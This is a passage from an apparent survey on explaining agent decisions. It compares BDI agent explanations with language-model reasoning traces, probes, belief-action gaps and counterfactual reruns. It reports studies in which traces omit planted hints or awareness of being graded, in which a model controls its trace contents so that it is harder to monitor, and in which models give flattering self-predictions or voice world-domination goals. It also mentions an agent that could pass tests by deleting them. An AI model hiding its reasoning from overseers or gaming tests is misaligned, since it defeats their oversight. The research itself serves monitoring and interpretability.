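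Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other, but the two rates have different denominators. The hint test measures how often the trace discloses the hint, counting only answers that the hint is thought to have influenced. The reversed-question test counts every pair, including the great majority in which the model knew the answer and no hidden leaning came into play. A low rate of unfaithfulness there means that strong hidden leanings are rare on such questions, not that the model would disclose one if it had it.

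Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the words may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that the answer may really be based on those facts. They think this is less likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the network's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. They also consider consistency across a pair necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model can give consistent answers for reasons it never states.

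All these percentages describe models that are now well over a year old and shouldn't be read as rates for current ones. A 2026 result suggests that the underlying problem goes beyond how much a model discloses. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the full written reasoning.

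### Reasoning that the action depends on

The title of *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) states the strongest conclusion one might draw from such results, that the real reasoning happens inside the network rather than in the text. The usual reply is that a trace that fails to mention an influence can still carry the computation the task needed. Anthropic allowed for this possibility in its hint study, noting that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning and that a harder task might force a model to show its real reasoning.

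A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a task takes more steps in sequence than that allows, the model has to carry intermediate results forward, which it can do by writing them down. For example, it may need many written steps to work out which of forty files is still locked after a long series of changes, but none to answer a multiple-choice question about a known fact.

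*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test of whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer at that point. If the answer is the same wherever the reasoning is cut, the later reasoning probably came after the conclusion was settled. They stress that whether reasoning was written after the fact is a separate question from whether it is faithful. Such reasoning can still correctly describe what caused the answer. The answer can also depend on reasoning that misdescribes its cause, for example if the extra text merely gives the network more room to compute.

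A stronger test is to swap the agent's reasoning for reasoning from a different situation. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports this test on agents built on small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which read a log and then decided whether to move a file. The researchers wrote the logs in pairs that differed in whether the file was locked, then gave the agent the reasoning for the other log in the pair. The agent's action followed the swapped reasoning. If the text had only given the model room to compute, its content would not have affected the action in this way.

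The same researchers also wrote logs in which the lock changed once before the decision, so that the opening statement was out of date. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted on the outdated statement more often than on the change, moving the currently locked file in 17 pairs and the currently unlocked one in 4. When it wrote its own reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. Here the reasoning partly served the same purpose as a BDI interpreter's updating of the belief base before it chooses a plan.

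*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents moving around simple grid worlds. When the researchers transplanted the opening part of the reasoning from one decision into another and then forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted text. But the agent's preferences between actions also sharpened around a point partway through the reasoning, and what it wrote after that point may have mattered less.

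Good evidence therefore supports the reply, at least for small models, which probably depend on written steps more than large ones do. But the reply answers a narrower question than most people ask. Suppose the agent writes that the file was locked, that someone has since unlocked it, and that it can now move the file. Swapping experiments can show that this reasoning produced the move, but not why the agent picked that file from several unlocked ones. The agent may have picked it because the user mentioned it first, and the trace can omit that reason even if every sentence in it influenced the move.

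People who oversee agents often care most about influences such as a leaked answer or a sign that someone is grading the work. Acting on these influences takes little computation. A model can use a leaked answer in a single step, so it doesn't need to write that step down.

### How readable current models' reasoning is

A trace is of little use as an explanation if people can't follow it, and developers' own reports for 2026 are mixed on whether they can. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes the reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. It also reports that the model was often aware of being tested or graded and did not always write this down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the awareness of grading inside the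 network, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. Like the planted hint, this awareness can affect what the model does without appearing in its written reasoning, though nobody planted it.

Results had improved a little by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses an automated audit of behaviour to compare models. Mythos 5.1 produced illegible or unfaithful reasoning slightly more often than Claude Opus 5, but less often than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This comparison ranks Claude models against one another, but does not give a disclosure rate like the 25% from the hint test.

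The September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning text. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep a subject out of its trace and still do its task, the subject's absence from the trace is weaker evidence that the model didn't consider it.

The next versions came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these models clearer communicators than their predecessors. That is a general impression, and a model can write clearer messages to its users without writing clearer reasoning.

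A trace full of private abbreviations may be accurate but unreadable, like the full list of rules behind a run of Johnson's simulated pilot. When a provider shows only a summary of the trace, the summary is easier to read but can omit or gloss over a step in the original.

### What a trace can replace in a BDI explanation

A trace substitutes better for some of the coffee function's missing inputs than for others, and best for the intention behind the next action. If an agent writes in a fixed format that it will now run the tests, an explanation can treat that as the agent's intention. In poker, this assumption would have been wrong only one or two times in a hundred. But the explainer should check a plan with many steps against the execution record before relying on it.

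The trace can also supply the shared goal that is missing from the execution record. A record may show that an agent failed to download a library and then copied files from another folder. If the agent wrote between these commands that the download had failed and that an older project contained the same library, the reader can infer that both commands were probably meant to obtain the library, and can then apply the rule for explaining recovery from failure.

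An agent's action is more likely to depend on a belief it wrote down if it had to work that belief out in writing. For example, if an agent writes out a long chain of changes and concludes that a file is now unlocked, its next action may well depend on that conclusion. We can test this by swapping the conclusion for a different one and checking whether the action changes. If the agent writes that an answer is correct because of some well-known fact, the answer is less likely to depend on that sentence, because the model could have reached the answer without writing it.

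Preferences are even harder to establish from a trace. Haiku wrote a rule for choosing between a call and a raise, then made a choice that went against it. A rule or ranking in a trace therefore cannot be treated as a valuing until someone has checked that the agent's choices follow it.

No trace can replace the complete list of conditions that the interpreter tested. If the coffee agent's explanation doesn't mention the weather, an engineer can check the plan library and confirm that no plan has a condition about the weather. There is no comparable list for a language model, because anything in its context can affect the action. Suppose a coding agent edits the right function, and its trace gives a sound argument from the failing tests, but a comment in one of the test files also names that function. Even if every sentence in the trace is true, an engineer cannot tell from it whether the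 comment affected the edit. To find out, the engineer would have to delete the comment and run the agent again.

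## Whether beliefs and goals ascribed to a language model predict its actions

The engineer could also explain the edit without the trace, by saying that the agent believed the fault was in that function and wanted the tests to pass. A BDI agent stores its beliefs and goals, but those ascribed to a language model are hypotheses. Researchers can look for evidence for them by asking the model, by using a probe to read the network's internal activity (its activations), or by working backwards from the model's choices to the beliefs and goals that would make those choices sensible.

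It is hard to infer an agent's belief and goal from a choice alone, because many pairs of belief and goal fit the same choice. If a language-model agent walks to the coffee shop, it may have believed that Ann was out and wanted good coffee, or believed that she was in and wanted to leave her in peace. We usually know roughly what a person wants, so we can infer their belief from their choice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of language models. They therefore usually measure the belief separately, by asking or probing the model, before they infer a goal from its choices.

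### Belief as whatever predicts the answers

Some philosophers think that successful prediction is all there is to having a belief. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view interpretationism and trace it to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Roughly, it holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Dennett wrote, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

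An interpretationist who says that a language model believed something is describing a pattern in its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. The disagreement matters for explanation because the interpretationist's description can be correct even if no single item in the network corresponds to the belief. By contrast, when the coffee agent cites `haveMoney`, it cites an item that its interpreter read.

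Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist standard into a test. If a model has a belief about an unknown fact, a single number representing its degree of belief should predict its answers to many different questions that depend on that fact. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average result. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case. In response to three, it estimated how likely the fact was, and in response to the other thirteen, it made a decision that depended on the fact, such as whether to screen the patient.

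Their equation for the decisions is:

`logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)`

Here z is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and a_j is the answer to decision prompt j, with 1 meaning yes. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, but all the prompts about one patient share the same z. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) equals −α/β, and a larger β makes the switch around that point sharper. If the switch comes at a belief of 0.2 and β is 2, the model would recommend screening 88% of the time at a belief of 0.4 and 16% at a belief of 0.1. When a prompt asks for a probability, a different equation treats the model's stated number as a noisy measurement of z.

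Smolin and Wilder inferred z, the hidden number describing each case, for new cases from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate in a domain and with a way of posing the decision that the researchers had left out when fitting the equation. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

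Asking for a probability was a good way to measure z. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. For weak models, the share was much smaller.

Weaker models also turned their beliefs into decisions inconsistently. An agent that maximizes its expected score should treat three of the instructions alike: screen if the probability is at least a third, decide whether to accept a bet that wins two points or loses one, and decide whether to screen when a missed case counts twice as much as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have one underlying belief but act on it differently depending on the wording. Their main equation allows for this by fitting a separate α and β for each prompt.

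The fit could reflect the patients more than the model, because any sensible predictor would give higher answers for an old patient with diabetes, whatever the prompt. A further experiment partly addresses this concern. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about the same case several times and answered questions after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written first. Answers were also generally better at predicting other answers given after the same piece of reasoning than those given after a different one. The inferred belief z therefore captures something about the particular run, not only how risky the case looks, so an explanation of one run should not use a belief inferred from another.

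A model's stated probability, such as the chance that a patient is ill, can still leave out information that the model used to decide. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for treating the stated probability as the belief behind a decision. First, once we know the stated probability, the decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill. If a model states 30% for every patient in a group but tends to diagnose the ones who are ill, its decisions use information that the stated probability leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards the actions that make sense for an ill patient.

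Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though mostly by a small amount. On average, knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and R1, and by 15% for Llama. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one. Even a model that met both conditions would only be behaving like some near-rational decision-maker with that belief, and they note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could do the same.

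### The belief-action gap in a grid world

Smolin and Wilder used only outputs as data, so their method can't detect information in the network that doesn't affect what the model does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues looked for such information in an agent built on the small open model gpt-oss-20b (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*). The agent had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square in a maze drawn in text. At each step the model saw the whole maze, wrote its reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

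They trained probes on the agent's activations to estimate its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated what it wanted using inverse reinforcement learning, which gives every state a value such that the agent's actual moves tend to lead to high-value states. They then used both estimates to calculate the expected regret of each move, which is the value the agent loses by making that move instead of the best one for the state it is in, averaged over the states it considers possible.

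Expected regret is the sum of the belief-action gap and the value of perfect state information. The belief-action gap is the value an agent loses by not taking the best single action under its beliefs. The value of perfect state information is what an agent already taking that action could still gain by learning the true state before choosing. Suppose an agent has to find Ann, and gives a probability of 0.7 to her being in her office and 0.3 to her being in the meeting room. Finding her at the first attempt is worth 1 and missing her is worth 0. The agent goes to the meeting room.

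```
expected value of the meeting room              0.3
expected value of the office (the best action)  0.7
value if it first learned where Ann was         1.0

belief-action gap              0.7 - 0.3  =  0.4
value of perfect information   1.0 - 0.7  =  0.3
expected regret                0.4 + 0.3  =  0.7
```

Only the 0.4 counts against the agent's consistency. The other 0.3 comes from not knowing where Ann is, and a perfectly rational agent with the same beliefs would have it too.

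The researchers compared the moves that the agent made after reasoning with moves that they forced it to make straight from the prompt.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though the estimated beliefs had become vaguer. On positions not used to train the probe, its best guess was within one step of the agent's true location 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Reasoning apparently made the agent more consistent without giving it a clearer idea of its location.

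The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from a poor estimate of what the agent wanted. In states not used for fitting, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over many positions tends to bring the expected values of the four moves closer together.

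An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows a similar problem with decoded beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same model in similar mazes and decoded a map of the maze from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the agent's bad moves would have been good if the decoded map had been correct, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the maze. But the decoded map predicted the agent's moves less well overall than the real maze did (82.5% against about 87%), so it is weak evidence of how the agent represented the maze.

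Okcu and colleagues also found three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. This makes it doubtful that the agent moved because it believed the way was clear. But we can't safely conclude that it knew about the wall and went anyway, because the question came in a separate query and may have led the model to work out something it hadn't worked out when it chose.

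#### When the agent settles on a move

To see how a decision forms, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose at once. They define the commitment point as the earliest point after which this forced choice never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 cases where the text clearly stated the final decision, the forced choice had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a reader who takes the statement as the moment of decision will usually place it too late.

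Before commitment, the forced choice switched six times on average. Changes in what the model reported about the maze explain few of these switches. The researchers asked it six questions about its current state throughout the reasoning, and an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of 682 switches. However, the questions covered only the walls next to the agent, the key and the door. A model might switch from left to up because it has traced the route to the key a little further, and the questions would not detect that. Simple misperception is therefore an unlikely cause of most switches, but beliefs about the route could still explain them.

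The model could still change its choice late in its reasoning. The researchers inserted a sentence at various points, saying that the model should double-check and that the correct move was its second choice. When the move it would eventually make had a probability below 0.7, the sentence changed the forced choice every time. Even at a probability of 0.95 or more, it changed the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6%.

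Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of activations that a probe could use to predict quite accurately how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, exactly as often as adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work better, but a probe can evidently read information in a place where changing it has little effect on the action. A probe reading can therefore support the claim that the network had certain information without supporting the claim that it acted on that information.

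### Why one study finds coherence and the other a gap

Part of the difference between the two studies' results may be due to the capability of the models they tested. Okcu and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b, which Smolin and Wilder did not test. Smolin and Wilder's good results come from their most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and they also found only loose connections between beliefs and decisions in their weaker models.

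The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. In the kidney, werewolf and survey questions, it has to estimate one uncertain fact and compare it with a threshold. In the maze, nothing is uncertain because the prompt shows every wall. The hard part is working out a route, and a model can fail at that even if it knows the maze perfectly.

The measures differ too. Smolin and Wilder check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, mostly by testing whether it ranks cases in the right order. A model can rank patients well and still make individual decisions that go against its own estimates. The belief-action gap counts every such decision, comparing it with what a probe found in the network. The questions about patients, players and surveys also asked for reasoning before the answer, so they are comparable only to the agent's moves after reasoning, when the gap was smaller.

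The findings are therefore compatible. A capable model's stated probability predicts its yes-or-no decision about an uncertain fact well. Knowing the state of a maze is not enough to predict how a small model will move through it. Neither study covers a capable model working with tools on a long task, where people often need explanations most.

### Stated goals and pursued goals

Neither study tests whether a model can state its own goals. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios.

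Medical diagnosis allows an exact comparison between a model's stated goals and its decisions. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever it puts the probability above 20%. Its decisions weight a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm, because at 20% the two risks balance (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If its stated weight for a missed illness is instead ten times that for a false alarm, it should already diagnose at about 9%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the models from their study of stated beliefs and also allowing them to decline to diagnose. The models' decisions were fairly consistent, so there was a pattern to report. Yet all the models did poorly at stating the weights that explained their decisions and at adopting different weights when a user specified them. The weights inferred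 from their choices described their decisions substantially better than the weights they stated.

A study using games found a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict moves in the final round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were off, most consistently about how much money the model itself would end up with.

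A preference can also be stable in one kind of choice and have no influence elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and used the choices to infer each model's ranking of the outcomes. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models were then given writing tasks, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges, which were also language models, preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome over the one for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could have written better entries for the outcomes they preferred.

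The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, although they did write worse entries when the money would go to a harmful cause. In BDI terms, the ranking works as a valuing when a model chooses directly between outcomes, but nothing suggests that it works as a desire that makes the model try harder. "It wrote a good essay because it wanted those people saved" would be a false explanation, even from a model that always chooses to save them.

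An agent can also make moves that its assigned goal does not explain. Arghal and colleagues gave an agent the goal of reaching a particular square in a maze. Some of the mazes had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wasted moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games.

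The measured gap between a model's stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask about them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models answer neutrally when asked for their preferences made those stated preferences match their forced choices in scenarios much better, because it removed comparisons on which the model had no clear view. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering that it depends, and the match fell to around zero or below.

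#### Asking a model about itself

Predicting one's own behaviour is a more direct test of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and compared these predictions with how often they actually did them. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35.

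The models' answers about themselves therefore seem to come mostly from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. The answers were also flattering: on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

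This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict decisions well, because the questions were about different things. A capable model's statement about a patient is a good guide to whether it will screen that patient, but its statement about how it generally treats patients is a poor one. Someone who wants to explain a decision should therefore ask the model about the facts the decision depends on and infer its goals from its choices.

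Some evidence points the other way. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that further training had made misaligned. When asked what goal they would pursue with nobody in control, these models gave answers that included world domination and eliminating human intervention. These stated goals are at least consistent with the training. But the training could have produced the same answers by making the models more likely to write harmful text in general, without giving them any self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that their self-predictions improved only for the kind of question used in the training. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

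### Useful predictions and false causes

Ascribing a belief and a goal to a model is useful for prediction if the ascription also fits choices other than the one that suggested it. Suppose a user tells a capable model to screen patients whose probability of kidney disease is at least 20%. The model estimates one patient's probability at 40% and recommends screening. If it believed the disease was fairly likely and wanted to follow the rule, we would expect it also to accept a favourable bet on the diagnosis, and not to screen a patient whose probability it put at 5%. For strong models, Smolin and Wilder's results support both expectations. An interpretationist would say that this explanation is complete.

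As a causal explanation, the same sentence also implies that the model would have decided differently if its belief had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Suppose the model actually recommends screening for everyone over 65, and also gives older patients higher probabilities. Its stated probability would then predict its decisions very well, because age affects both. But the belief would not be the reason for the decision, and persuading the model that a certain 70-year-old was healthy would not stop it from recommending screening. The coffee agent's trip to the shop, by contrast, did depend on its belief that it had money.

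It is also easy to mistake a goal that predicts an agent's moves for their cause, as the useless key shows. "It wanted the key" predicts the wasted moves better than the assigned goal does, but we still don't know whether the agent would make any effort to get the key or whether the letter K in the text only made a few uncertain moves more likely to go toward it. Blocking the short route to the key and seeing whether the agent takes a longer one would help distinguish these possibilities.

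"It wanted the tests to pass" and "it wanted the program to work" both predict the coding agent's edit to the faulty function. They predict different actions only when the agent could make the tests pass without repairing the program, for instance by deleting a failing test. Until an engineer has seen the agent in that position, its choices give no reason to prefer one goal over the other. If asked which goal it has, the agent would probably give the same answer as any AI assistant.

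## Answering "why this and not that?" and testing the reasons given

People mostly ask an agent about a particular action that surprised them, rather than about its goals, usually because they expected a different action. A contrastive question has the form "why X and not F?", where F, the foil, is the action the agent didn't take. Winikoff extended the coffee function to answer such questions for BDI agents by treating the foil as a filter. The answer still explains X, but it leaves out factors that don't help explain why the agent did X and not F.

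### How a foil filters the factors

The filter removes goals that are above both X and F in the goal-plan tree, along with the conditions on their branches, because the agent would have had them either way. It keeps the preconditions of X but removes those of earlier actions. Winikoff's reason is that someone who asks about X presumably found the earlier actions unsurprising. The filter keeps failed conditions and valuings only if they belong to a choice above X but not above F, or to the lowest choice above both, where the two paths separate.

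In the coffee case, the full answer to why the agent fetched its own staff card had six factors. If the user asks why it did not borrow a colleague's card instead, the answer needs only two: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that card to borrowing one. Both actions serve the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so the answer omits that desire and the belief that some card was available. It also omits Ann's absence and the comparison with the shop, because they belong to the choice between kitchen, office and shop, which is higher up the tree.

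With a different foil, the explanation may be no shorter. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of walking to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree and the same rules keep all six factors. The answer includes Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the shop, because the rules keep every closed branch at the choice where the paths separate.

A valid foil F for an action X is an action that the agent could have done instead of X. Checking this directly would mean searching through possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler condition. X and F must lie below the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its branch. The valid foils for fetching one's own card are borrowing a colleague's, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil, because the agent would have to walk there first.

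Users often have a foil in mind but don't state it. The function then checks every valid foil and keeps a factor if it survives the filter for at least one of them. In the coffee case, that brings back all six factors. The rule allows no valid foil for the agent's next action, going to the kitchen, because the agent has already chosen its branch. A user who first notices the agent on its way to the kitchen would have to ask about the earlier action.

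To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees, each with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels. For every action in each tree, a program compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each valid foil. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

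These results measure how long explanations are when the foil is known, but a short explanation helps only if the foil is the one the user had in mind. In one of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. If the foil is tossing the pancake, the answer is that the robot has a spatula. A user who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would need to know that the first side was ready, which the filter removed. Winikoff suggests letting users state the foil.

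### The event that ruled out the alternative

"Ann was not in her office" gives the condition that ruled out the office branch. A user who saw Ann at her desk ten minutes earlier may also want to know when the agent stopped believing she was there. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer contrastive questions with events from the agent's log. Their method finds the plan that produced the action, then searches the plan library for plans whose steps include the foil. If there are several, it picks the one whose trigger and conditions are most like those of the real plan. It then lists the conditions that the foil's plan requires and the real plan does not. For each condition, it searches the log backwards from the moment of choice for the last event that made the condition false.

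Their main example is a household robot that orders five beers online when its owner expected it to take one from the fridge. The plan for taking a beer requires the belief that the fridge contains one. According to the log, the robot deleted this belief when it reached the fridge, then selected the plan for ordering more. The answer consists of these two events and the order itself. Winikoff's method would return the same condition, that no beer was available, but not the deletion of the belief.

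The event can be too close to the decision to explain much. In another of Davies and Esfandiari's examples, a car turns left instead of right, and the event is the deletion of its belief that the route goes right. The useful reason is the traffic report that caused the deletion, but the method can find it only if the log links the two. The method also assumes that some unmet condition blocked the foil. If both plans were available, the log would have to record why the interpreter chose one. In all three test scenarios, which were small programs, an unmet condition blocked the foil.

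### Where the user and the agent disagree

Both methods need to know what the user expected. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, let the agent find out by asking. Each participant in their dialogue has its own version of the agent's plans, priorities, beliefs and perceptions. One asks why the agent did or did not do something at a certain time. An action is explained by the plan that contained it, a plan by the beliefs in its condition, and a belief by the perception or earlier plan that added it. The other participant can accept each claim, dispute it or ask for the reason behind it. An agent asked "why not F?" can ask why the user expected F, and the user must then give the plan and beliefs behind that expectation.

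In one sample dialogue, a rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to a sampling site. The participant playing the human names the plan for driving on and the three beliefs it requires. The rover agrees that it was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the site. But the human believed the terrain had been safe since time 6, and the rover had perceived at time 15 that it no longer was. In a second dialogue, a robot inspects barrels when the human expected it to inspect a wall. The human thought the wall had priority, but the robot's program gave the two tasks equal priority.

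Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because the replies keep moving to earlier times, and that if the two participants disagree about which action took place, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a missing plan, a difference in priorities or a perception. The proofs assume that both participants apply the program's rules correctly and forget nothing, which would be hard for a person. In the sample dialogues, a second software agent played the human. Dennis and Oren chose these samples from a large number of dialogues because they made intuitive sense, while many of the others lacked a clear direction.

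### Rerunning an agent that has no list of options

These methods rely on a finite list of options and a record of why the agent rejected the ones it didn't choose. A language-model agent has neither. A user can supply one option by naming it, for instance by asking a coding agent why it edited a function instead of deleting the failing test. But deleting the test was possible throughout, so no event in the execution record ruled it out, and no stored ranking placed it below editing the function.

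One can instead change the situation and run the agent again. This shows what the agent would have done if something had been different, which is evidence about why it acted as it did. Two scores summarise the results for each factor.

```
necessity score    =  share of reruns with the factor changed
                      in which the decision differs from the original

sufficiency score  =  share of reruns with only that factor kept
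                      in which the decision matches the original
```

Suppose a language-model agent takes over the coffee errand. Its instructions describe the three sources of coffee and include three other facts: Ann is out, the user likes good coffee, and a colleague has sent a message praising the shop. The agent goes to the shop and explains that it did so because Ann was out and the user likes good coffee. An engineer reruns the errand ten times without changes, and the agent goes to the shop nine times. Then, for each of the three facts, the engineer reruns the errand ten times with only that fact changed and ten times with only that fact kept.

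| Factor | In the explanation? | Changed: agent went elsewhere | Kept alone: agent went to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is out | Yes | 8 of 10 (necessity 0.8) | 2 of 10 (sufficiency 0.2) |
| User likes good coffee | Yes | 2 of 10 (necessity 0.2) | 7 of 10 (sufficiency 0.7) |
| Message praising the shop | No | 6 of 10 (necessity 0.6) | 9 of 10 (sufficiency 0.9) |

The decision clearly depends on Ann's absence, but the agent seldom goes to the shop for that reason alone. The necessity score of two out of ten for the user's taste is almost no evidence that taste mattered, because the agent went elsewhere in one run out of ten even when nothing had changed. The message that the agent never mentioned scores higher than the user's taste on both measures.

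The engineer can also answer contrastive questions by looking at where the agent went instead. Suppose it went to Ann's office in all eight changed decisions with her present, and to the kitchen in all six changed decisions without the message. Then Ann's absence explains why the agent chose the shop over her office, and the message, which the agent's explanation left out, explains why it chose the shop over the kitchen.

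### How well cited factors match the scores

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of this kind on five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper counts eight because it treats GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four models. In one task, the model read a client's profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, each from a different category, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 invented cases.

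The model also had to choose the three factors that had influenced it most from a fixed list and rank them. When the researchers repeated the question, the text at a given rank changed about a quarter of the time with the fixed names, compared with about nine times in ten when models could use their own words.

The researchers measured necessity by replacing a client field with the most different valid value, or by deleting a risky passage. They measured sufficiency by marking the other 17 fields as unknown, or by deleting the other risky passages. They did three reruns per factor for each score. They then used a rank correlation to compare the model's order with the order of the scores. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

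| Average over the eight models | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor outscored the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor outscored the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

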